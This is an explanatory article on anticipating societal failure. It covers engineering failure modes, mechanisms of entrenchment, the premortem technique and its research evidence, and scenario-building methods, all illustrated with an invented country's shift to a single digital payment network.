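# Anticipating how societies fail: scenario methods, their use in design, and their value as evidence about civilisational risk

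## What a societal failure mode is and how it becomes entrenched

Anticipating societal failure means imagining how a society could go wrong, early enough that people can still prevent or reverse the failure. Some planners write accounts of possible futures. Others assume that a plan has already collapsed and work out why, or have officials act out a hypothetical crisis. The practice draws on futures studies, decision psychology, disaster preparedness and the design of institutions. Its subjects range from the failure of a single public service to civilisational risk, meaning human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of human control over the future.

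Much of this work rests on two ideas that were first applied to things smaller than whole societies. A failure mode, a term from engineering, is a specific way in which something stops working. Economists and political scientists developed the idea of entrenchment, the process by which an arrangement becomes steadily harder to reverse.

### From components to societies

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a failure mode as the manner in which failure occurs. Examples include a valve not opening and an engine not starting. One part can have several failure modes. IEEE's *Failure Mode* gives the example of a capacitor, which can fail as an open circuit or a short circuit, or drift from its proper value, and each of these affects the surrounding circuit differently.

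The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) distinguished a failure mode from its cause (the defect, misuse or physical process behind it) and its effect (the consequences for the part, the assembly containing it and the whole system). The Department also required contractors to define failure in writing for each item, in terms of performance and allowable limits. The analysis cannot start without this definition, because nobody can tell whether a pump that delivers forty litres a minute has failed until someone has specified how much it should deliver.

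A societal failure mode is a specific way in which a society's institutions or shared systems stop doing what people depend on them for. One example is that the losing party in an election cannot get a court to hear its complaint before the winner takes office. Someone could check whether this had happened and could design against it, whereas "democracy declines" is too vague for either.

Suppose a country moves nearly all its payments onto one digital network. Shops stop accepting cash because handling it costs more than it brings in. Banks close branches and remove cash machines. Firms that transport cash go out of business, people stop keeping cash at home, and new shop staff never learn to run a till without the terminal. Nobody plans it, but shops, banks and citizens gradually lose the means to trade without the network.

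This network, like the capacitor, can fail in more than one way. It can stop for everyone. It can keep running but shut out some people, perhaps those whose identity papers have lapsed. Or it can run for everyone while the balances it records slowly become inaccurate. Each failure needs a different remedy. A stock of emergency cash helps during a two-day stoppage but does little for a family shut out for a year.

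The Department of Defense used the term "single failure point" for a part whose failure brings down the whole system when neither a spare nor an alternative procedure makes up for it. In the first years of the invented country's move, the network is not a single failure point, because a shop with a dead terminal can still take banknotes. It becomes one later, without any change in the network itself, as banknotes and the habit of using them disappear.

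Disaster researchers separate a failure from the shock that sets it off. Cooke, introducing their field to people who forecast global catastrophes, distinguishes the hazard (an earthquake, say) from vulnerability, which is how prone the things in its path are to harm (poorly built houses, no warning system). In Cooke's account, the outcome usually depends more on the vulnerabilities than on the hazard. If a flood in the network's data centre leaves households unable to buy food because there is no cash, the flood is the hazard, the absence of cash is a vulnerability, and the inability to buy food is the failure mode. A software fault or a quarrel with a foreign supplier could produce the same failure mode, so a planner who has identified it can prepare without guessing which shock will come. A complex and tightly connected system can also break down through its own internal behaviour, without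 any outside shock.

A failure mode also differs from a change that people merely dislike. Shopkeepers may resent the payment network's fees, and older customers may miss banknotes, while everyone can still pay for what they need. Whether this counts as failure depends on the purpose of a payment system. The network works if its purpose is just to let people trade, but if it is also meant to let them trade without the state seeing every purchase, it has failed since the day it opened, even though every terminal works.

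Engineers can settle such questions by looking at the specification, but institutions seldom have one. The economic historian David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, remarked that the wider system of typists, typing schools and machine makers was "nobody's design", and the same is true of most of what a society relies on. Defining failure by what people depend on helps somewhat, because dependence can be observed, for example by counting the households that have no other way to pay. The analyst must still judge whose dependence matters and how much service is enough. Calling something a failure involves that judgement, and readers can dispute it only if the analyst has stated it.

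### Scenarios, forecasts and worst cases

A scenario is a described sequence of events leading from the present to a possible future, offered without a claim that it will happen. In one scenario for the invented country, the last cash-handling firm closes, a faulty update stops the network on a Friday evening, supermarkets lock their doors on Saturday, and by Monday mayors are issuing paper vouchers that shops in the next town refuse. A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as a 3% chance that the network will stop nationwide for more than 48 hours within five years. Events can count for or against a forecaster's record but not a scenario writer's, because the scenario writer made no claim about probability. Readers can still ask whether each step in a scenario could plausibly follow from the one before.

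A worst case is the most severe outcome that a planner considers reasonable to prepare for. Its probability may be tiny or unknown. Different planners also choose different worst cases. A payments engineer may choose the longest plausible outage and a meteorologist the heaviest plausible storm, and neither may consider an outage during a storm. A planner can develop a worst case into a scenario, and a forecaster can estimate its probability, but both require further work.

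### Four mechanisms of entrenchment

The invented country could have kept cash at little expense in the first year, but ten years later it would have to rebuild the cash-handling trade. Four mechanisms make such a change harder to reverse over time, and they usually work together.

**Increasing returns to adoption.** Some things become more useful to each person as more people adopt them. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where cars arrive at about the same time and no driver prefers either side of the road. At first people drive on both sides. By chance, one side comes to have more drivers, and everyone else then has good reason to use it too, whether or not it is the better side.

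*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the mathematical version. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. In an example that Puffert's *Path Dependence* adapts from the article, some adopters start with a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the others start with the reverse. Each technology's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already chosen it. While the two stay close, people choose the one they prefer. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even those who prefer B do better with A, so everyone picks A from then on. If the two kinds of adopter are equally common, the lead moves like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. Given enough adopters, one technology will reach a lead of more than 20, and which one does so depends on who happened to arrive early.

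The result can also be worse for everybody. In a second set of numbers, A's return starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adopters, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. Each newcomer sensibly chooses A. After ninety adoptions A returns 19, but B would have returned 31 with the same number of adopters.

Railway gauge is the historical example. George Stephenson used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle, then on the early public railways. Later lines nearly always matched the lines they joined. Puffert reports that over half of the world's routes now use this gauge, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected to Arthur's model, arguing that people can foresee such traps and that the owner of B could therefore sell below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert accepts the logic but replies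 that people in the historical cases mostly lacked the foresight it requires. Early railway builders were serving local traffic and did not expect their lines to meet.

**Vested interests.** People who gain from an arrangement will defend it after the reason for it has gone. British railways kept hauling small, antiquated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. Scott, whose research Puffert summarises, found that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Scott also showed that few coal users benefited from small deliveries, which another historian, Van Vleck, had said the small wagons made cheaply. In the invented country, the network's operator and the banks that have sold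 their branches would be in the same position as the wagon owners.

**Loss of skills and alternatives.** An arrangement also becomes harder to leave as people forget how to do without it. David's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which took shape in the 1870s partly to stop the type bars of an early machine from jamming. Later machines removed that problem, and some used a layout called "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that can spell most English words. By then typists had learned to touch-type on QWERTY. They could not change their habits, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival machines, who could change the keys cheaply, began to offer QWERTY too.

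Scholars dispute how much was lost. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a later rival, the Dvorak keyboard, paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that those experiments were dubious. Puffert accepts the criticism but cites an ergonomist's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than its alternatives. The claim that early accidents shaped the outcome has held up better. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) tested it with probability calculations and found strong support. An alternative can also lose out before it matures. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) traced the dominance of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy's early work on submarines, which gave that design a long head start over others that might have been better.

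**Law and expectations.** A legislature can make an arrangement hard to repeal by writing it into a constitution, but it can get much the same result without a legal barrier. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, use the example of Social Security, the American pension programme. Congress could repeal it by ordinary statute, but the people who draw on it or expect to will defend it. Franklin Roosevelt intended this, boasting that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme. In the invented country, the network would be entrenched by law if employers had to pay wages through it, and by expectation once families arranged their savings on the assumption that it would always be there.

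The Social Security case also shows that entrenchment need not be bad. In *Democracy's Long Game*, the sociologist Paul Starr told DiMaggio that he uses the word neutrally, for the rule of law as much as for privilege. Entrenchment becomes a problem for the planner only when it entrenches a failure mode or the vulnerability behind one.

### Degrees of entrenchment

Starr also described entrenchment as a high barrier to reversal and denied that it makes anything permanent. The height of the barrier varies widely. Many New Deal policies vanished quickly, while Social Security stayed. North American railways settled on a common gauge soon after long-distance traffic grew, but Spain has kept its own because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion. The British wagons disappeared soon after the state nationalised both railways and collieries, which removed the ownership rights that had protected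 the wagons. American slavery was the extreme case. By 1860, Starr noted, investment in slaves exceeded all US investment in railways and manufacturing, and it took a war to end slavery.

In Arthur's model, the subsidy needed to change someone's choice grows as more people adopt the same option. Suppose that everyone so far has chosen A. After thirty adoptions, a person who leans towards B gets 11 from A and 10 from B, so any subsidy to B above 1 would persuade that person to choose it. After ninety adoptions, the subsidy would have to exceed 7. Small subsidies to B then achieve nothing, as Arthur observed, while a large enough one shifts the whole market to B. Switching is easiest at the beginning, when people know least about what the arrangement will do.

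Liebowitz and Margolis argued that if the costs of switching exceed the benefits, the existing arrangement is the best one available and it is a mistake to call it inefficient. That may be right at the time of the comparison, but it leaves open whether people should have let the costs grow so high. Part of the cost can also come from rules that a government can change, as the coal wagons show.

Measuring entrenchment outside a model is much harder. Levinson and Sachs define it as political change having become more difficult than it otherwise would, or should, be, but they doubt whether the concept has clear boundaries, since nearly every successful policy creates supporters who defend it. Defining entrenchment by the cost of reversal avoids the word "should", but the analyst still has to decide which costs to count. For a payment system, these would include retraining staff and running two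 systems side by side for months.

### Two harder cases

Leaded petrol was a societal failure even though it worked well as a fuel. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s because a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and it did so for decades. The institutions that people relied on to keep poison out of the air failed, and no shock caused them to. All four mechanisms then helped to entrench the failure: refiners and engine makers designed around each other's products, the additive's producers defended their sales, other remedies for knock received less attention, and regulators treated the fuel as normal.

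Countries phased out leaded petrol all the same. From the mid-1970s new American cars carried catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so each new car added a customer for unleaded fuel and gave filling stations more reason to stock it. Increasing returns now favoured unleaded fuel. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Phasing out leaded petrol took decades and could not undo the damage to children who had already breathed the lead. Entrenchment is a measure of how hard an arrangement is to change, so a planner has to ask separately whether the harm can be undone.

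A slow decline that most people welcome is harder to classify. In a hypothetical town, incomes rise and families buy cars, which they are glad to have. Bus routes lose passengers and close one at a time, and few people object. After twenty years, a resident who cannot drive has no way to reach the hospital. No single closure was a failure, and a majority would say that transport has improved. By the definition used here, the town has a failure mode because some people depended on the buses and can no longer do what the buses made possible. Someone who thinks the town's duty was only to serve most travellers will reject that verdict. More data on bus use will not settle the disagreement, because it is about the purpose of the town's transport.

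The problem is worse when decline is gradual. Cooke, summarising Karin Kuhlemann's work on neglected catastrophic risks, notes that people then change their idea of what is normal, often without being aware of it. A child who grows up in the town may never think of the hospital as somewhere people can reach by bus. The Department of Defense's analysts used the term "undetectable failure" for one that no available method would reveal to the operator. Their practice of writing down allowable limits in advance offers a partial defence. If the council had recorded, while the buses still ran, that every resident should be able to reach the hospital within an hour, someone could have noticed the year in which that stopped being true.

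## Premortems: assuming the failure and explaining it

In a premortem, participants assume that a plan has already failed and write down why, so that they can find possible failures while the plan can still change. For example, a council can set a limit on journey times to the hospital only if somebody has imagined that the buses might stop running.

The psychologist Gary Klein described the method for business readers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). He blamed many project failures on people's reluctance to voice doubts during planning. Asking for comments may not be enough to overcome that reluctance. In a 2022 conference class that McDermott (2023) attended, Klein gave the audience time to read the workshop agenda and then asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed that some of the events were in an odd order but had explained it away.

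### Klein's procedure

A typical session has five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone privately writes down every reason for the failure they can think of, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of seeming impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason. They keep going round until the group has recorded them all.
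5. After the session, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, the leader asks the team to explain what did go wrong, rather than what might go wrong, as in an ordinary critique. At one very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. People can more comfortably offer that as an explanation for an imaginary failure than as a prediction about a project their chief executive favours.

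Klein also describes a premortem on software for military planners of air campaigns. A man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would not fit easily on some of the laptops in the field, so users who needed quick results would wait hours. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy, gives fuller instructions in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017). Participants list risks in silence for up to 20 minutes, so that the most talkative members cannot steer the others. They then read out one risk per turn, so that the first speaker cannot use up everything on the next person's list. The group works on remedies together, and each member marks the three risks that worry them most. EFCOG also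 suggests inviting "wild card" members, experienced people from outside the project who are likely to challenge its assumptions. It recommends holding the session early, while people can still criticise the plan without seeming to criticise a colleague.

### A premortem on the payment network

Suppose the finance ministry in the invented country, three years into the move to digital payments, plans to pay all pensions through the network and stop subsidising cash machines. It invites an engineer from the network's operator, managers from a bank and a supermarket chain, a mayor, and a charity worker who helps people replace lost identity papers. The session leader explains the plan, then tells them that five years have passed and the plan has failed so badly that the minister has resigned. The participants write for ten minutes, then go round the table several times to build a list that includes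 the six causes below. For each cause, they add who could act on it and a signpost, which is an observable event, named in advance, that would show a scenario is beginning to come true.

| Cause | Who could act on it | Signpost |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update stopped the main system and its backup together | The operator, by updating the backup a week later | Engineers ask to skip the week's delay |
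| The last cash-transport firm closed, so no banknotes reached the shops | The central bank, by paying two firms to stay in business | Only two firms remain |
| Shop staff had never taken a payment without a terminal | The supermarket chains, by holding a yearly practice day | A chain cancels its practice day |
| People with lapsed identity papers lost their pensions for months | The ministry, by continuing to pay during an appeal | More than 500 appeals have waited over 30 days |
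| A foreign government banned exports of a part that terminals need | Nobody in the country can prevent the ban, but the operator can stock spares | The foreign government begins to require export licences for such parts |
| A new minister cut the emergency cash reserve | Nobody in the room can bind a future minister, but parliament could write the reserve into law | A draft budget omits the reserve |

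A signpost has to appear early enough to leave time for a response. The closure of the last cash-transport firm would be easy to observe, but by then the trade would be gone, so the group chose an earlier signpost. Klein expected a premortem to make teams more alert to early signs of trouble, though his five steps do not include writing those signs down. A training sheet titled *pre mortem* comes closer, telling teams to address their two or three greatest concerns immediately, schedule another meeting for the rest, and review the list periodically.

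### The 30% claim

Klein cited only one piece of research to support the method. He wrote that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened, "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

The experiment showed something narrower, as Collins points out in *The premortem*. People gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain than when they considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones might be useful or might be padding. Certainty also mattered more than whether the outcome lay in the past or the future, which suggests that imagining oneself in the future matters less in a premortem than the leader's instruction to treat failure as certain.

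Klein described a count of reasons as if it measured how often people were right. Researchers can call a reason correct only if the outcome happened and its cause is known.

Later writers took the claim further. EFCOG told its members that studies had shown an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) cites both the 1989 experiment and Klein's article but reports the result much as Klein did. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health-services paper, describes the 30% as an improvement in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, although the original finding was about how many explanations people produce.

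### Whether the reasons are better

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) did test the quality of the risks identified, in an experiment that Collins describes in detail. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. Senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique each team had used. A "quality" risk was one that scored above 70 on both measures.

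The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The researchers had based the exercise on a historical case, and the premortem teams were also better at finding the serious risks that people had missed in that case. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether people identify correct reasons, but it covers a single case with around twenty teams. In the abstract of *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation on the experiment, Gallop claims superiority over brainstorming in "three of the hypothesis tests", which implies that the premortem was not superior in all of them.

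Brainstorming is also a fairly weak comparison. Klein's method combines a declared failure with private writing and turn-taking, and a team might gain a good deal from the writing and turn-taking alone. In one experiment from another series, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a method in which they considered the worst case. The two methods produced no significant difference in the number of reasons or solutions, although the ideas fell into different categories. A further experiment in the series gave 82 people a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem did produce more reasons. The premortem therefore produces extra reasons less dependably when the alternative also directs attention to a bad outcome.

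EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems from real projects at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. The sessions averaged about three hours and identified 1,232 risks in total. When project teams later drew up their formal risk registers, 313 of the 425 entries, or 74%, came from the premortems. The teams had held the premortem first, then used a structured review of each project activity to look for risks it had missed. The review supplied the other 26% of the entries, and about the same proportion of its risks were serious. EFCOG concluded that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques do, but the order favoured the premortem, because whichever method goes first will find most of the obvious risks.

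### Confidence and action

Premortems reliably make people less sure of a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, under five conditions. The premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

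Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students evaluating a plan for responding to a possible security breach at their university. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task (d = 0.81, a large effect by convention). A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between people who did a premortem alone and those who did it in a group, though a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

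Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Nobody carried out the H1N1 plan, so the experiment cannot show whether the students' confidence became more accurate. A premortem on an excellent plan might leave people more doubtful than they should be.

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer tested for side effects in three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an unspecified outcome, or did no exercise. The premortem made people less confident, especially compared with those who had imagined success. It also led them to blame the imagined failure more on things outside their control,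 such as bad luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. The groups did not differ in whether they took action to improve their results.

These participants worked alone on personal goals, without the colleagues and project manager in Klein's method. Even teams may identify a problem without fixing it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held premortems early in a year-long project. The teams averaged 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex, with too many levels, for example, but few teams scaled back their designs.

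Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) opens with a guess by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that fits this result. Kahneman expected that a premortem on a plan about to go ahead would rarely stop it but would probably lead to small changes that everyone saw as improvements. Klein's laptop story describes such a change, because the developers already had the faster algorithm. The game teams, however, would have had to give up part of the game they wanted to make.

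The best evidence for a practical benefit comes from a study of army cadets in the same series as the engineering task. Working in teams, 52 cadets did six field exercises with little time to plan, using a premortem for half and a standard military method for the rest. With the premortem they committed fewer fouls, were less prone to fixation, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. The cadets carried out their plans, and researchers observed the results. The cadets also controlled everything they needed to change and learned within the same exercise whether the change had worked.

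### From a project to a society

The last of Klein's five steps depends on a project manager who can revise the plan, and the payment network has no such person. The operator can delay its own updates, but it cannot make supermarkets train their staff, and the central bank, which would have to pay the cash-transport firms, took no part in the premortem. The students who assessed the H1N1 plan had no part in carrying it out either. The experimental evidence about action therefore comes from individuals and small teams with direct control over their own work.

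Shared responsibility also makes the finding about blame harder to interpret. A football fan who blames luck for a bad prediction may be making an excuse, but a bank manager who says that the bank could not have kept the country's cash supply going by itself is telling the truth. Every organisation at the meeting can truthfully say the same, so the meeting can end with an accurate list of causes and nobody responsible for any of them. Recording who could act on each cause partly solves this if the organisations named agree to act.

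A premortem can suggest useful design changes even for failures the designers cannot prevent. *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, 2022) describes two premortems on a scheme to lend devices through rural libraries, so that people with little experience of computers could reach a human tutor by video. In about an hour and a half, the six designers listed 30 failures and 33 possible solutions, 15 of which none of them had considered before. For example, they could not keep an outside video service running, but they could have the device tell users that an outage was temporary and not their fault, so that a nervous beginner would not give up.

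The designers also noticed that every librarian they had worked with was enthusiastic about the programme. A librarian who had not chosen to take part might describe the device as difficult, or skip the instructions. Some borrowers might damage it and hide the damage. The six designers imagined these people without having them present, but planners cannot count on doing so. In the invented country, the bank manager and the engineer might have written several pages about outages without thinking of the pensioner with lapsed papers. The charity worker thought of her because he meets people like her every week. EFCOG includes wild cards for this reason, which is stronger when the people most exposed to a failure have no role in running the system.

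Bringing in more organisations may, however, make participants less candid. Klein's method addresses the awkwardness of criticising a colleague's plan. A bank may have other reasons to keep quiet about a weakness in its systems when its regulator or a competitor is listening. Imagining a failure does not remove those reasons, and none of the experiments discussed here tested whether people speak as freely among rivals as they do within a team.

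Many societal failures also develop without a plan that anyone could be briefed on. In the invented country, one shop after another stopped taking cash, each for its own reasons. Organisers can still run a premortem in such cases by declaring that a service has failed and asking participants to explain why. In *Developing a single-session strategy for the implementation of take-home naloxone*, researchers told community pharmacists that pharmacies were not providing naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, and asked them why. The pharmacists wrote down ideas in groups of two or three. They could all recognise the failure even though no single plan covered what each of them did at the counter.

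They could do so because the researchers had defined the failure for them. In the payment network, the ministry might count the plan as a success if 99% of pensions arrive on time, while the charity worker would say it failed the remaining 1%. If the leader announces a national outage, people will write about software and spare parts, but if the announcement is that thousands of pensioners have had no income since the spring, they will write about identity papers and appeals. Klein's leader avoids the choice by saying only that the project failed, which works when a team already agrees on what success would be. For a whole society, organisers could run a separate premortem for each failure mode, much as Bettin and colleagues held one session on tutoring and another on borrowing and returning the device. They could also leave the failure undefined and treat any disagreement about it as a result.

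A premortem also lists causes separately, while societal failures often need several causes together. In the invented country, a two-day outage leads to hunger only if shops no longer trade in cash and their staff cannot work without terminals. Engineers can represent such combinations with fault tree analysis, which starts from the failure of a whole system and traces the smaller events that could jointly produce it. Bettin and colleagues note that this method is poorly suited to discovering the faults. They add that designers cannot analyse each component in turn until they know what the components are. Nobody has a list of a society's components, so a premortem is a reasonable way to begin. Somebody then has to work out which of the six causes would need to coincide, and in what order, to leave the shops without customers who could pay.

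## Building sets of scenarios by hand and by computer

A premortem produces a list of causes of failure, and a scenario arranges some of them in a sequence. Planners usually write several scenarios, because people who have only one tend to treat it as the expected future and prepare for nothing else.

Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, compare planning for a single predicted disaster to the story of Noah, who survives because he knows exactly which disaster is coming. In their view, the same way of thinking is why people often ask existential risk researchers what they should worry about most. Beard and Hobson prefer methods that explore many possible futures.

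Using several scenarios can also help people who disagree, because they do not have to settle beforehand which is most probable. A bank manager who trusts the payment network can begin with a future in which it works well, then consider one in which it does not.

### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn developed scenarios in the 1950s at RAND, an American research institute, where he studied how a nuclear war might unfold. In France, Gaston Berger was encouraging planners to prepare for more than one future. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, trace how the practice then spread to business. In 1967 the oil company Shell began a study of the year 2000, and by 1972 it regularly used scenarios in its planning. Pierre Wack, a Shell planner trained in the French tradition, described the work in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985, which made Shell the example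 that other companies tried to follow.

There is only weak evidence that scenarios helped Shell respond to the 1973 oil crisis faster than its rivals. In the usual account, Wack's team had shown Shell's managers a future with a sharp rise in the oil price before Arab producers cut supplies that October, so the managers understood the crisis sooner and adapted faster. The evidence is mostly anecdotal and comes mostly from Shell, and Wack was describing his own work twelve years later. A scenario's resemblance to the crisis does not show that it changed Shell's decisions, or that those decisions explain the company's later success. An internal review in the early 1980s found that when Shell failed to act on its scenarios, the main cause was how it made decisions after receiving them.

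In the other famous case, facilitators with experience at Shell ran workshops at Mont Fleur for South African political and business leaders as apartheid was ending. The participants produced four scenarios, including "Ostrich" and "Flight of the Flamingos", which the country's media repeated for years. Practitioners credit the workshops with helping the peaceful transition, but here too nobody can separate their effect from that of the negotiations taking place at the same time.

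Spaniol and Rowland found that for more than a decade, scholars have complained of weak theory and chaotic methods, then proposed another theory or classification of methods. They argue that if the complaint is true, the field needs far more empirical work to choose between its existing methods. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) had counted more than two dozen methods in *The Current state of scenario development*.

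### Two axes and four futures

The best-known method comes from the appendix to Peter Schwartz's 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*. Suppose the finance ministry in the invented country uses it to decide whether to stop subsidising cash machines:

1. The group lists the driving forces that could affect the payment system over the next ten years, such as the age of the population, the reliability of the network, the number of shops that accept cash, the supply of terminal parts and the rules on identity papers.
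2. It sets aside the forces whose direction is fairly certain. The population will grow older in every scenario.
3. From the rest, it chooses two that are both important and uncertain, and draws them as crossing axes.
4. It writes a story for each of the four quadrants.
5. It derives signposts from each story and tests the plan against all four.

Here the group has chosen the reliability of the network and the acceptance of cash.

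| | Most shops accept cash | Few shops accept cash |
|---|---|---|
| **Long outages are rare** | "Spare wheel": the country pays for a cash system it hardly uses. Signpost: members of parliament question the subsidy. | "Smooth road": payments are cheap, and people forget how to trade without terminals. Signpost: retailers drop cash handling from staff training. |
| **Long outages are common** | "Back to banknotes": people keep cash at home and shops stay open during failures. Signpost: withdrawals rise after each outage. | "Locked doors": each outage closes the supermarkets, and mayors issue vouchers. Signpost: engineers postpone maintenance while more shops refuse cash. |

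Ending the subsidy saves money in the two upper quadrants but does great harm in "Locked doors". A cautious ministry might keep enough of the cash system to make that future survivable.

The method is easy to teach, and people remember the four stories. However, ten uncertain forces give 45 possible pairs of axes, and the group develops only one pair, which determines the problems it notices. The pensioner whose identity papers have lapsed could go hungry in any of the four futures, but her problem doesn't stand out in any of them because neither axis concerns who can use the network. If the charity worker had persuaded the group to use the strictness of identity checks as an axis, the pensioner's case would have appeared in two quadrants, but the group might have missed the outages.

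FoAM's *scenario methods* adds that all four stories concern a single issue at a single scale. The axes may also depend on each other. In the invented country, frequent outages would give shops a reason to accept cash again, so "Locked doors" might not last. The story needs a reason why shops still don't accept it, perhaps that no firm is left to deliver banknotes.

### Starting from small signs

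A government team can also build scenarios without choosing axes. For *Risks on the Horizon* (2024), the EU Policy Lab, a team within the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, started from "weak signals", small pieces of evidence that something new may be emerging. The team turned them into ten short news stories from imagined futures. In workshops with more than 60 people, participants put the change described in a story at the centre of a "futures wheel". They asked what it would cause, what those effects would cause in turn, and which risks and opportunities lay at the end of each chain.

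In one chain, the internet becomes less reliable, people go back to cash, and unrecorded payments make illegal trade easier. This chain could be useful to the invented ministry because it treats the ministry's remedy for an outage as a source of crime. The team identified 44 developments and 40 risks, which it sorted into ten clusters, including disrupted supply chains, the erosion of democracy, social division and a "lawless society".

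The team then ran a Delphi survey, in which respondents can revise their answers after seeing what others have written. The 92 participants rated the scope of each risk, from one person to nearly all generations, and its severity, from imperceptible to crushing. Using the most common answer on each scale, the team classed 29 of the 40 risks as globally catastrophic. It classed three as existential: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and loss of power by humans.

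These ratings don't measure how probable a risk is, because the scales covered only scope and severity. The threshold for "globally catastrophic" was also low. A risk qualified if respondents thought it global and "endurable", so a slow pace of technological innovation was included. "Loss of power by humans" is hard to interpret because its cluster covers both political representation for animals and dependence on artificial intelligence. Some respondents commented that people could switch machines off, and others that humans decide what rights animals have.

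Respondents rated none of the 40 risks insignificant, and the Joint Research Centre took this as a sign that its method was robust. The ratings suggest that the list contains few trivial risks, but they cannot show which risks are missing. When the team asked respondents what to add, 54 suggestions were narrower versions of risks already listed. Only three were new: aliens, a shift in culture-based values and the loss of cultural heritage.

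### Stories that branch

*Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo* (Davies, Beard and colleagues, 2024) describes ParEvo, an online method designed by the evaluation consultant Rick Davies in which participants write the futures themselves. A facilitator writes an opening paragraph, and each participant anonymously adds a paragraph about what happens next. Everyone reads these paragraphs, chooses one to continue, and adds another. After several rounds the story has become a tree, in which some branches have many continuations and others end early.

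Davies and colleagues compare two exercises at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In the first, the final storylines grew from four of the first-round paragraphs. In the second, up to ten people wrote for eight rounds and finished with nine storylines, all of which grew from two first-round paragraphs. A facilitator who counted only the final storylines would miss this difference in variety.

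Participants then chose the most and least likely storylines, and the most and least desirable. In the second exercise, three storylines were each chosen as the most likely by some people and the least likely by others. An averaged score would have hidden that disagreement, which a planner can investigate by asking what each side knows or assumes.

In ParEvo, the storylines that continue tend to be the ones participants want to write about. An outage with looting may attract several continuations while a backlog of pension appeals attracts none. The software keeps the abandoned branches, so a facilitator can ask whether people dropped an idea because it was implausible or dull. Groups had completed 19 exercises by mid-2022, and the Cambridge centre (CSER) has since used the method to examine how geoengineering might be governed. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are hard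 to evaluate, partly because facilitators do not have to report what happened afterwards.

### Testing a plan in thousands of futures

All of these methods leave planners with a handful of stories. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) objected that any small number of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong. They proposed using computers to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, then looking for a plan that does reasonably well across them, an approach they called robust decision making.

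Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND about the uses of imperfect models. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's combat modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were for insight. This raised the question of why anyone should trust the insights of a model whose predictions they would not trust. Robust decision making offers a partial answer, because a model that cannot predict which future will happen may still show which assumptions a plan depends on.

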